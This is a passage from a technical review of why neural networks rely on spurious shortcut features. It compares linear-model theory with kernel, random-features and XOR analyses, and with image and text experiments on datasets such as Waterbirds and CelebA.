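where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one. The ratio α_s/α_c, called amplification, sets how available the shortcut is compared with the core feature. It plays the same role as the scale factor k in the theory of adversarial training.

Because both features are noisy signals of the label, the optimal classifier can also use the shortcut. Its weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c on the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s on the core feature. If both features are 90% predictive, the weights are equal. If the core feature stays at 90% and the shortcut is 85% predictive, the shortcut's weight is 0.41 times the core weight. The shortcut's weight is zero when the shortcut is about 78% predictive.

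Hermann and colleagues therefore measure bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's. To calculate reliance, they run each classifier on 900 points on a grid of hidden-feature values and compare how well its decisions match the sign of each feature. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a model that used both equally would have a bias of about 0.67.

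### What the activation function and depth change

Hermann and colleagues' standard network had eight layers of 128 units each. Between layers, it applied ReLU, a nonlinear activation function that sets negative values to zero. They trained the network on 3,200 examples with squared loss for 100 passes through the data, and averaged the results of ten runs for each setting.

When both features were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive. The pattern also appeared when the covariance between the features was 0.4 or 0.8.

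They then varied the model. A network with one hidden layer and no activation function, which makes it linear, showed little bias at any of the settings. Adding ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to the hidden layer created a clear bias. At an amplification of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, deeper ReLU networks had a larger bias on the same data.

The linear result is what least squares would give after enough training. Without a penalty, rescaling the inputs does not change the predictions of least squares, and for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, its decision boundary is optimal. But at an amplification of 32 and equal predictivity, gradient descent on a linear model learns the strongest direction in the input about 3,700 times as fast as the direction that separates the two features. A linear model stopped after it has learned the first direction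 but before it has learned the second would rely almost entirely on the shortcut.

The apparent disagreement with Lim and colleagues comes from how reliance is measured. They found that features of large clusters dominate even a fully trained linear network. But that network is the best linear predictor for their noisy clusters, so its bias would be zero if its reliance were measured against the best linear predictor, as it is here. A nonlinear activation changed little when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in a plane. Changing the cluster sizes tilted the network's decision boundary only when the variance within clusters was large, as their linear theory predicts.

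Hermann and colleagues varied availability in two other ways. In one experiment, they passed the core feature through several random tanh layers before adding it to the input and kept the shortcut's embedding shallow. Networks were biased towards the shortcut even though both features had the same amplitude. In the other experiment, they drew the features as a circle and a square whose colours showed the feature values. ResNet-18, an image network, was biased towards the larger shape when trained on these pictures, and at a size ratio of 4 this held even when the larger shape was less predictive. Area in an image thus has a similar effect to amplification in a vector, which could help explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

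### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. They make three approximations:

- The network has two layers and unlimited width.
- The variance within each class is so small that the data lie almost at two points, Aμ and −Aμ. The entries of Aμ are a₁μ₁ and a₂μ₂, the scale of each feature times its mean.
- A quadratic replaces the function of the angle between two inputs that appears in the ReLU kernel. It is about 6% too high for inputs in the same direction and 17% too low for perpendicular ones.

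Under these approximations, the linear kernel's only eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue is the dot product of the input with Aμ (up to scaling). The ReLU kernel has that eigenfunction and a second one, which does not change when the input's sign flips.

To test for bias, they multiply the scale of one feature by a factor b and calculate how well the new prediction function aligns with the old one, ignoring their overall sizes. They define the model's sensitivity to the feature through the derivatives of this alignment at b = 1. In the linear network, rescaling only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant. The alignment therefore stays at 1, and the sensitivity to both features is zero (Theorem 3). In the ReLU network, the sensitivities differ, and the difference has the sign of

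a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

By this criterion, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean (Theorem 4). If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the shortcut has the larger product once it is amplified by a factor of only about 1.24.

The theorems support the experiments less than they appear to, because they are about alignment, which does not measure reliance. In the approximation, the linear network's output is proportional to ⟨Aμ, x⟩, which puts a weight proportional to a_i²μ_i on each hidden feature. If two features are equally predictive but one has twice the scale, the larger one gets four times the weight. By the measure used in the experiments, this is a bias of 0.75, although the network counts as unbiased under Theorem 3. A linear model corrects this by learning the second direction in the data, but the small-variance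 approximation sets that direction's eigenvalue to zero.

The effect in the ReLU network is also tiny. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and doubling the scale of one of two equally strong features lowers the alignment by only about one part in four million. The theory gives a direction for the bias but cannot account for its size in the experiments.

Lim and colleagues object to the small-variance assumption for a different reason. They show that real datasets have considerable variance within clusters.

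### A wide random-features model as ridge regression

Bombari and Mondelli explain the effect of a nonlinear activation differently. They started from a two-layer ReLU network trained on images. Even with almost no penalty, the network kept a substantial spurious covariance C, whereas unpenalized least squares on the basic model would have a C near zero.

To explain this, they study a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. For an input z with 2d coordinates, its output is

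φ(Vz)ᵀθ,

where V is a random matrix with N rows, φ is the activation function, and training changes only θ. Theorem 2 states that if N is much larger than the number of examples n, and n is proportional to d, the model's output on a new input is close to that of linear ridge regression with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²N).

Here λ is the penalty the user applies to θ, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the sizes of the activation function's linear part and the remainder on standard Gaussian inputs. The second term shrinks as the network gets wider. The first term does not depend on λ, so even an unpenalized network behaves like a penalized linear model.

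The proof shows where the extra penalty comes from. Dot products between the random features of different training examples are close to those of a linear model, because the nonlinear parts nearly cancel. But the dot product of an example's features with themselves has an extra contribution of μ̃². In matrix form,

ΦΦᵀ/N ≈ μ₁² ZZᵀ/(2d) + μ̃² I,

where the rows of Φ are the random features of the training examples and those of Z are the inputs. A constant added to the diagonal acts exactly as a ridge penalty does. The nonlinear part gives each training example a nearly private direction, like the noise coordinates in Sagawa and colleagues' model of memorization.

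The activation function determines the size of the extra penalty. Bombari and Mondelli put the ratio μ̃²/μ₁² at roughly 0.1 for tanh and about 0.01 for a nearly linear activation that adds a small cubic term to the identity function. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, they estimate extra penalties of about 0.05 and 0.005, respectively. In their simulations without an explicit penalty, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation. In the earlier example of independent pairs with ρ = 0.8, which has the same number of examples per feature, these penalties would give C values of about 0.09 and 0.01.

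The theorem allows labels that are nonlinear in the inputs and a new input from a distribution with a different covariance, so it also covers predictions after a shift in the spurious correlation. It assumes an odd activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Bombari and Mondelli expect the result to hold more generally. The bound on the error shrinks very slowly with d, by a factor of about d^(1/8), so for moderate sizes the simulations are better evidence than the bound.

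### Whether the two accounts agree

Both accounts imply that a nonlinear activation can make a network rely on a spurious feature that an unpenalized linear model does not use. They differ on whether the network's predictions must be nonlinear for this to happen. In Bombari and Mondelli's account, the network still makes the predictions of a linear model with a penalty, and the penalty causes the reliance.

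A penalty can reproduce the bias in Hermann and colleagues' data without any nonlinearity. Suppose both features are 90% predictive, with scales of 32 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of τ = 0.5, a linear model gives the shortcut 2.2 times the weight of the core feature, measured on the hidden features. That is a bias of 0.56. Linear models are therefore unbiased only when trained to convergence without a penalty.

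But this does not show that an implicit penalty caused the bias in the experiments. For 3,200 examples, 100 dimensions and tanh, the formula gives an extra penalty of only about 0.003. With the inputs scaled as the theorem requires, the resulting bias at an amplification of 32 is about 0.17. Strictly, the theorem does not apply here, because it assumes inputs that spread over many directions, and these inputs lie in a two-dimensional plane. With thousands of examples in a plane, a network can learn a curved decision boundary, which it could not do if it were equivalent to linear regression.

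Varying the amount of data could help distinguish the two accounts. The extra penalty is proportional to d/n, so it disappears with enough examples per dimension. Hermann and colleagues' kernel theory assumes unlimited data, so the bias it predicts would remain. Neither account includes the learning of new features, because one uses a fixed kernel and the other a fixed first layer.

### How a network begins by imitating a linear model

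Even when both layers train, a wide two-layer network can follow nearly the same path as a linear model early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier proof of this result. In its data, each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and Gaussian noise.

Theorem 4.1 gives each vector's contribution to the output during this stage. Both grow in proportion to training time. For two classes of equal size and a majority share of p, the rates are proportional to

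‖v_c‖² for the core vector and (2p − 1)‖v_s‖² for the spurious one.

The spurious contribution grows faster when the second rate is larger, which matches Fazla and Hashemi's later condition for early mistakes on the minority.

Theorem 4.3 describes the approximating linear model at convergence, assuming that the minority's share of the data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Let R_s and R_c be the standard deviations of the noise along the spurious and core vectors, each divided by the vector's length. The core feature then contributes at most about √2 R_s/R_c to the output, whose target is 1 or −1. If its relative noise is ten times that of the spurious feature, it contributes at most about 0.14. As in the linear model, noise in the core feature shifts weight to the cleaner spurious feature.

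Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, uses the early difference between groups. It clusters the examples of each class by the network's output in the first few passes and samples small clusters more often. SPARE works well on standard image benchmarks, but it depends on the network learning the spurious feature clearly first. Like *Just Train Twice*, it identified the minority poorly on Qiu and colleagues' staircase functions.

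The theorems cover only the part of training when the network resembles a linear model. Yang and colleagues argue that the spurious contribution persists in the later, nonlinear stage because the majority's loss is already near zero, but they do not prove this. The more recent XOR analysis described below follows both layers well beyond the point where a first-order approximation works.

### Features that differ in complexity

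Amplification changes the size of a feature but not the function a model has to compute. To vary the function, Qiu and colleagues use inputs made of bits, each equal to 1 or −1. One type of feature they use is parity, the product of a chosen set of bits. Parity becomes much harder for a network to learn as the set grows, because no smaller group of the bits carries any information about the product. The core feature is the parity of one set of bits and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the parity of a smaller, separate set and equals the label in a fraction p of the examples.

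In one experiment, two-layer networks with 100 hidden units trained on a continuous supply of new examples, and the time they took to learn the core feature was recorded. A spurious feature simpler than the core feature delayed this learning, and even one almost as complex caused some delay. The strength of the correlation between the spurious feature and the label made little difference until it passed a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. But even when the spurious feature matched the label in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

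A calculation of the first gradient shows why complexity matters so much. With d input bits, a spurious parity of s bits and a core parity of c bits, the gradient on the spurious bits is larger than the gradient on the core bits by a factor of roughly

(2p − 1)d^((c − s)/2).

This is a factor of about 80 when d = 100, p = 90% and the core parity has two more bits than the spurious one. In the two-coordinate linear model with equal scales, by contrast, the core weight always grows faster than the spurious weight at first.

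Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the loss on majority examples is low, so they contribute little to the gradient. If one part of the network has reached the best possible prediction from the spurious feature alone, and the rest has learned almost nothing, the gradient on the core feature is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.96 at p = 60%, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%, which fits the threshold in the experiments.

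Some hidden units put most of their weight on the spurious bits and others on the core bits, with little overlap between the two groups. One reason is the ReLU function. If a unit's weight on a spurious bit is larger in absolute value than all its core weights together, that bit alone determines whether the unit is active, and the gradient on the unit's core weights is zero. The spurious units therefore stop learning about the core feature and use up part of the network's capacity. At high p, the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core one, while at p = 60% it gradually lost the spurious feature.

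In most of their theory, Qiu and colleagues assume this division into separate parts or train the layers one after the other. Li and colleagues also start from two disjoint subnetworks in their game-theoretic analysis. These assumptions allow exact calculations but do not explain how a network reaches the divided state.

### A spurious feature that suppresses XOR

Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar remove most of these assumptions for a specific case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their inputs have d bits, and the label is y = −x₁x₂, so the core feature is the XOR, or parity, of two bits. The spurious feature is the bit x₃, which agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. The other bits are noise. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

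Margalit Glasgow proved that such a network can learn XOR when there is no spurious correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that when there is one, the spurious bit can still determine nearly every prediction after about the same number of training steps (Theorem 3.2). As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. The theorem requires the minority's share to be much smaller than 1/log d, and it also places conditions on width, step size, batch size and the size of the starting weights.

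The proof divides training into three phases, the first of which is very short. Each hidden unit has a weight on x₃ and an output weight, and the two may start with opposite signs. By the end of the first phase, the two have the same sign in every unit, so every active unit pushes the output towards the sign of x₃.

In the second phase, the spurious weights grow geometrically, because a unit with larger weights also receives larger gradients. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they start with a disadvantage. For starting weights of size θ and step size η, the changes per step are approximately

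- η(|w_sp| + θ) for a spurious weight,
- at most η|w_sig| plus a term of order ηθ/√d for an XOR weight, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The first gradient on the spurious bit, x₃, does not depend on XOR, but XOR produces a useful gradient for a unit only after that unit has some weight on the right combination of x₁ and x₂. By the end of this phase, x₃ decides the prediction on almost all inputs.

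The third phase takes up most of the training. The majority's margins are now large and positive, and the minority's are about equally large and negative. If g is their typical size, a spurious weight changes by approximately

ηw_sp(p − 1/(1 + e^(−g)))

per step. It continues to grow as long as g is below log(p/(1 − p)), though more and more slowly. Meanwhile, the growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of about e^(−g). In the second phase XOR was only slower to develop, but now the spurious feature actively suppresses it.

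The outcome seems to differ if the minority's share stays constant as d grows. The spurious weights eventually overshoot the point where their growth stops and then shrink, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and a sufficiently large minority, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The units again split into separate XOR and spurious groups, and the network did not completely forget the spurious bit.

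LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve a simplified model of a single unit. In this model, the spurious weight starts at its equilibrium, and the XOR weight starts near zero and grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)log(p/(1 − p)). The table gives the time an XOR weight starting at 0.001 takes to overtake the spurious weight, where time is the step size times the number of steps.

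| Majority share | Core gradient compared with no spurious correlation | Margin g at which spurious growth stops | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4.6 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 6.9 | 571 |

The second column uses Qiu and colleagues' formula, which agrees with the loss weights in this model. Both analyses describe the same slowdown, but the newer one also proves that, for the extreme correlation, the network reaches the state where the slowdown occurs. The result covers only one simple core function, one spurious bit and one hidden layer.

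### Differences between architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) extends the distinction between predictivity and availability to larger models. Each feature is a noisy parity on its own block of bits. The noise sets the feature's predictivity, and the block's length determines how hard the feature is to learn, since the model must find which half of the bits matter. Paren compares a fully connected ReLU-type network (an MLP) with a small Transformer.

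In one experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, while a sixth always matched it. After training on 8,000 examples, both models fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the sixth feature if its block had ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, both models could still learn the sixth feature with a block of 12 bits, but not 14. Models can therefore fit the training data by combining weak shortcuts with memorization instead of learning a perfectly predictive feature.

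When trained on new examples at every step instead of the 8,000 repeated ones, the MLP became more accurate throughout, but the Transformer often did worse. When the data contained a single feature, the Transformer handled noise better and the MLP handled long blocks better. In a simpler test with two competing features, both models always used the better feature when trained on at least 80,000 examples.

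The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and more regularization. Some of its failures happened because training stopped before it could fit the data. Still, the results show that a feature's availability depends on the model as well as the data, since the same feature can be easy for one model and hard for another.

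### Effects that a linear model cannot produce

A linear model of the original bits cannot learn XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, x₁ and x₂ each have zero covariance with the label, so the best linear predictor is (2p − 1)x₃. This predictor gets every minority example wrong, and more training or data doesn't help. The network makes the same errors during the phases above, but it can compute the right answer.

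Adding the product −x₁x₂ as an extra input reduces the problem to the four-point data with B = 1, where a linear classifier gets the minority right from the first step. This changes only the representation, not the examples or the correlation. A linear model can represent differences in scale, noise and correlation, but not the difficulty of constructing a feature, because the researcher constructs the features in advance.

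The linear model has a mild form of suppression. In the four-point data with exponential loss, the spurious weight can slow the core weight's growth to as little as 2√(p(1 − p)) times the rate without it, which is 0.6 times at p = 90%. But the core weight has a gradient from the start, even before the model has learned any of the core feature. In the XOR network, a hidden unit needs some weight in the right combination before it can learn more, and the spurious bit can prevent that weight from growing. A linear model has no hidden units, so one feature cannot stop another from forming.

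Very wide linear networks train like a single linear layer, so they also cannot explain why bias increased with depth in Hermann and colleagues' ReLU networks. The nonlinear theories above do not explain it either, because their main results concern networks with one hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues report that deeper networks behaved like their two-layer networks on Boolean data, so the effect of depth may depend on what makes the spurious feature easier to learn.

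## Experiments on networks trained with known shortcuts

Most of the results so far come from synthetic data. To test them on images and text, researchers add a shortcut to the data, such as a coloured line, or use a dataset with labels for the spurious attribute. Nobody knows the correct weights of an image network, so these experiments test whether effects go in the direction the linear model predicts, and seldom whether they have the predicted size.

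### Model size and small groups

The theory of memorization predicts that, under reweighting, models large enough to fit every training example do worse on the minority than smaller models. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. The CelebA task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is a spurious attribute. For this task they trained a ResNet-10, a small image network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each picture through a fixed ResNet-18, computed up to 10,000 random features from its output, and trained only a logistic regression on those features.

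The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Wide networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error below 42.4%. Average error, however, fell as the models grew. A stronger ridge penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

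The large models did worst on the smallest groups, which were blond men and waterbirds on land. Subsampling provides evidence against a shortage of examples as the explanation, because it keeps the blond men and discards other people until only 3.4% of the CelebA training set is left. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the narrowest network trained on the full set with reweighting. Training on the majority examples had therefore made the large network worse at recognizing blond men, as the comparison of weight norms predicts.

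It is less clear how much of the error came from gender. Subsampling also balances the labels, and blond people and waterbirds are each the rarer class in their dataset. Class weights have as little effect as group weights on a network that fits its training data exactly, so some of the error could be a bias against the rarer label. Subsampling to balance only the labels would help separate this bias from the effect of gender.

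The Waterbirds result also provides little evidence about deep learning, because the trained part of that model is linear. Only the CelebA experiment trained a whole network, and in that network the width affects both which features it can learn and how easily it can memorize.

### Geometric skew in image networks

According to the theory of geometric skew, a classifier uses the spurious feature because fitting the minority takes much smaller weights than fitting all the data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* first tests this theory on a linear classifier whose inputs were random features of handwritten digits and one two-valued spurious feature. As the correlation between the spurious feature and the label rose in the training data, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily on data with the correlation reversed.

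Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour correlated with the class only during training. The network's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more when the correlation changed. They attribute this to geometric skew, since a ResNet also needs larger weights to fit a larger share of CIFAR-10. This agrees with the theory, but they did not vary the weight norms alone, so the experiment does not isolate geometric skew as the cause.

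In two of their other experiments, the planted feature had no visible link to the label. For the first, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by 20% or more. They trace the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. For the second, they drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image. Making the line brighter at test time reduced a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27%.

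Measuring error by label and tint in the training data would not have revealed these failures. The line causes a failure because the planted feature and the core features share pixels, which the linear model rules out by giving them separate coordinates. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the same geometric reasoning still applies once one accounts for this overlap, but the simple two-block model would not have predicted the failure.

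### Duplicating the majority

Geometric and statistical skew normally occur together because a larger majority group also contains more varied examples. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by duplicating images. They took a set of images without a spurious feature and made two versions of each, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. These formed a balanced control set. For the experimental set, they duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature cannot come from geometric skew.

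The experiments used a fully connected network trained on digits, with an extra channel whose pixels were all on or all off, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured line added to the images. The tests varied both the planted feature's correlation with the label and its size. In both tasks, the network trained on data with duplicated majority images was more vulnerable to these changes. This supports the theory of slow convergence, which predicts that the majority's share matters even if its images add nothing new.

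The duplicated CIFAR-10 set had 455,000 examples and the control set had 50,000, so one pass through the duplicated set takes about nine times as many training steps. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce the skew, so they are unlikely to explain the result. A penalty on the weights could explain it, because it makes the number of copies matter even at convergence. Both CIFAR-10 sets contained only 5,000 unique images, which made the networks inaccurate overall. The effect might be smaller or larger with more varied data.

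### Deleting a spurious input

Khani and Liang tested their result that deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy and affects groups unequally. They trained two-layer networks on CelebA to predict whether the person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One network received the photograph and a separate input for whether the person was wearing earrings, and another received only the photograph. They used 1,000 labelled photographs for training and averaged the results over 50 runs. They also tested self-training, in which the network with the earrings input labelled 50,000 more photographs to train a network without that input.

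| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Deleting the input lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy by 26 points for people who wore only earrings. The overall change depends on how common each group is. If the four groups were equally common, deleting the input would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%.

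These results fit the linear theory, but they also have a simpler possible explanation. Khani and Liang's theorem concerns core features without noise. A small network trained on 1,000 photographs recognizes lipstick imperfectly, so the earrings input could help by providing additional evidence about whether the person is wearing lipstick.

Their experiment on pairs of digits suggests that a shortage of data is at least part of the cause. Beside each digit to be recognized, they placed a second digit that was from the same class 90% of the time, and they gave the network the second digit's label as an extra input. Removing that label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% but raised accuracy on pairs from different classes from 53.4% to 64.1%. The gap between the versions with and without the label shrank with more training examples.

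The experiment on toxic comments used logistic regression on word frequencies, which is itself a linear model. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the model treated the groups more equally. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across the 17 terms fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 on non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on the toxic ones and rising by 19 on the rest.

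The theory's premise fails here because the identity term carries information that the remaining words lack. Khani and Liang found comments that are toxic when they are about some groups but not others. They also found labels that looked biased, including a toxic label on a comment that simply stated that a user is gay. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from reproducing the annotators' prejudices.

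The theory predicts that deleting one spurious feature increases reliance on another that resembles it. Khani and Liang found a small change in this direction with the CelebA network. When the network also received hair colour as an input, choosing the worst value of the earrings input for each person lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. After they deleted hair colour, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 16.8 points.

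The other prediction, that self-training reproduces the first model's predictions exactly, was wrong. In the earrings-only group, the self-trained network was 58.7% accurate, compared with 33.3% for the network that labelled its data. The linear proof assumes that the core features determine the spurious one exactly. The self-trained network may have done better because it could not reliably find earrings in the photographs, and so could not copy errors that depend on them.

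### Penalty strength and easy backgrounds

In the linear model, reliance on the spurious feature, measured by the spurious covariance C, approaches zero as the ridge penalty does, provided there are enough examples. Bombari and Mondelli tested this on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. Linear regression behaved as it had on Gaussian data. C was close to zero for very small penalties, peaked at a penalty of about 10, and then fell.

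A two-layer ReLU network gave a similar curve at large penalties, but C stayed clearly positive at penalties near zero. Bombari and Mondelli attribute this to the extra penalty from the activation function. The same happened with a network that distinguished boats from trucks in CIFAR-10. Among these experiments, the basic linear model fails most clearly in these two cases.

Their formula for the extra penalty does not strictly apply to trained ReLU networks, but it gives a plausible estimate of the penalty's size. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of boats and trucks, each with about 3,000 pixel values, and for ReLU the ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is about 0.36. The extra penalty would be about 0.11, and C was already rising at penalties of that size in the Gaussian simulations. But incomplete training or the features learned by the first layer could also keep C above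 zero. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of images would help distinguish these explanations, since the extra penalty is inversely proportional to the number of images.

Bombari and Mondelli also predicted that C rises when most of the variance of the spurious features lies in a few directions, which makes those features easy to learn. To test this, they partly whitened the backgrounds of the boats and trucks, which spreads the variance more evenly. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the lower C was and the higher the ordinary test loss was. They divided the largest variance by the total, so a change in the background's overall strength cannot explain the trend.

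This is better evidence than the Gaussian simulation of easy features, where the correlation rose with the largest eigenvalue. Whitening by an invertible linear map preserves all the information in the background and changes only how large a weight the model needs to use it. But the models were linear regression and random features, both with a penalty of 1, so the experiment confirms the theory on real images but doesn't show that a network that learns its own features would respond the same way.

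### Eigenvalues in a trained network

If shortcuts correspond to directions with large eigenvalues, a network should learn them first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tests this on a pretrained ResNet-18 with a measure of availability. For a list g of labels, each 1 or −1, and the network's kernel matrix K, availability is

gᵀKg/(‖g‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The value is high if the labels line up with the eigenvectors of K that have the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns the network can learn fastest.

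Lim and colleagues computed availability from 500 random training images in Waterbirds and in CelebA. In both datasets, availability was higher for what they call the shortcut label than for the true label. The network's predictions on the test images also agreed more often with the shortcut label.

The second finding holds by construction, and the first may largely do so too. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at what the network predicted on the test images. In a kernel model, the directions with large eigenvalues contribute most to the output early in training. Any labelling that resembles the output will therefore tend to score well, whether or not it describes a shortcut. Choosing a label in advance, such as the background in Waterbirds, would give a fairer test.

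Their experiment with planted patches avoids this problem. They put a patch in the corner of 95% of the images of handwritten digits 0 to 4 and 5% of the images of digits 5 to 9. As they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its availability in a two-layer ReLU network rose. Enlarging the patch therefore affects the kernel in the same way as amplifying a feature in the synthetic data. However, availability measures how fast a network can learn the patch, not how much the trained network relies on it.

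Lim and colleagues also split the output of a small convolutional network into its eigenvalue components and mapped which pixels affected each one. Components with large eigenvalues depended mainly on the patch in the digit images, on the background in Waterbirds, and on the background or the edges of the face in CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour. They acknowledge that the measure can miss a shortcut if the true label depends mostly on a stronger one.

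### Whether the last layer is to blame

The linear model takes the features as given, so only the weights on them can be wrong. A deep network ends in a linear layer that reads features built by the earlier layers. If the analogy held strictly, refitting that layer alone would repair the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in 2022 and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They refit the layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

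In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label, and a skewed version, in which it matched the label in at least 127 of every 128 images. They then trained two networks side by side. The first was trained on only one version of the data. The second copied some of its layers from the first after every step and trained the rest on the other version. The architecture, optimizer and number of steps were the same throughout, so only the data differed.

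Tsoy and Konstantinov's results include both combinations that matter for the linear analogy. The table gives error rates on clean Waterbirds test images for four image networks, all pretrained on a large set of other photographs. The two middle columns are calculated from the shares of the error increase that they report.

| Network | All layers clean | Only last layer skewed | Only last layer clean | All layers skewed |
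|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 10.9% |

Retraining the last layer on clean data removed about two-thirds of the added error in three of the networks and four-fifths in ConvNeXt-T. Across all the datasets with the strongest skew, the share ranged from 67% to 88%. The features these networks learned from skewed data therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognize the birds, which supports last-layer retraining. But ResNet-18 still made more than three times as many errors as it did after fully clean training. Its last layer was retrained on a clean dataset as large as the original training set, which is far more clean data than is usually available in practice.

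The column for a skewed last layer is more surprising, because a linear layer trained on almost perfectly skewed data made hardly any extra errors when the features beneath it came from clean training. The last layer did not use the shortcut, even though the shortcut was as predictive as before.

The linear model can explain this if the earlier layers set the scale and noise of its inputs. Clean training does not push a network to represent the background strongly, and it makes the core features nearly noise-free, as the error of about 2% indicates. A linear model with such inputs should put little weight on the spurious feature. Skewed training changes both conditions. The linear theory may describe the last layer well but leave out the process that determines how strongly its inputs encourage reliance on the spurious feature.

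The CelebA results fit this pattern less well. When the last layer was trained on skewed data, using features learned from clean data, ConvNeXt-T's error rose from 5.8% to about 8.4%. Removing gender from a representation of faces may be harder than removing a pasted background from a representation of other images.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread through the network. They divided each network into six blocks and tested them one at a time on CIFAR-10 images with a digit blended strongly into the corner as the shortcut. A single skewed block in an otherwise clean network caused at most 10% of the full increase in error, while a single clean block in an otherwise skewed network prevented up to 76% of it. The contributions did not add up to 100%, so the harm depends on how the layers adapt to each other.

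In these experiments, earlier blocks encoded the spurious feature, and later ones, especially the last layer, lost the core features. The location of the encoding varied widely. The networks encoded the corner digit in early or middle blocks, but encoded gender in CelebA mostly in the last block before the linear layer. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of this variation, so a repair that targets particular layers would have to be adapted to each combination of the two.

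### Text classifiers

Most results in the linear theory concern discriminative classifiers, which learn to predict the label from the input, an assumption that is seldom examined. A generative classifier instead learns how likely each input is under each label and picks the label that makes the input most likely. Li, Kumar and Pathak argued in 2025 that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for language models in text classification.

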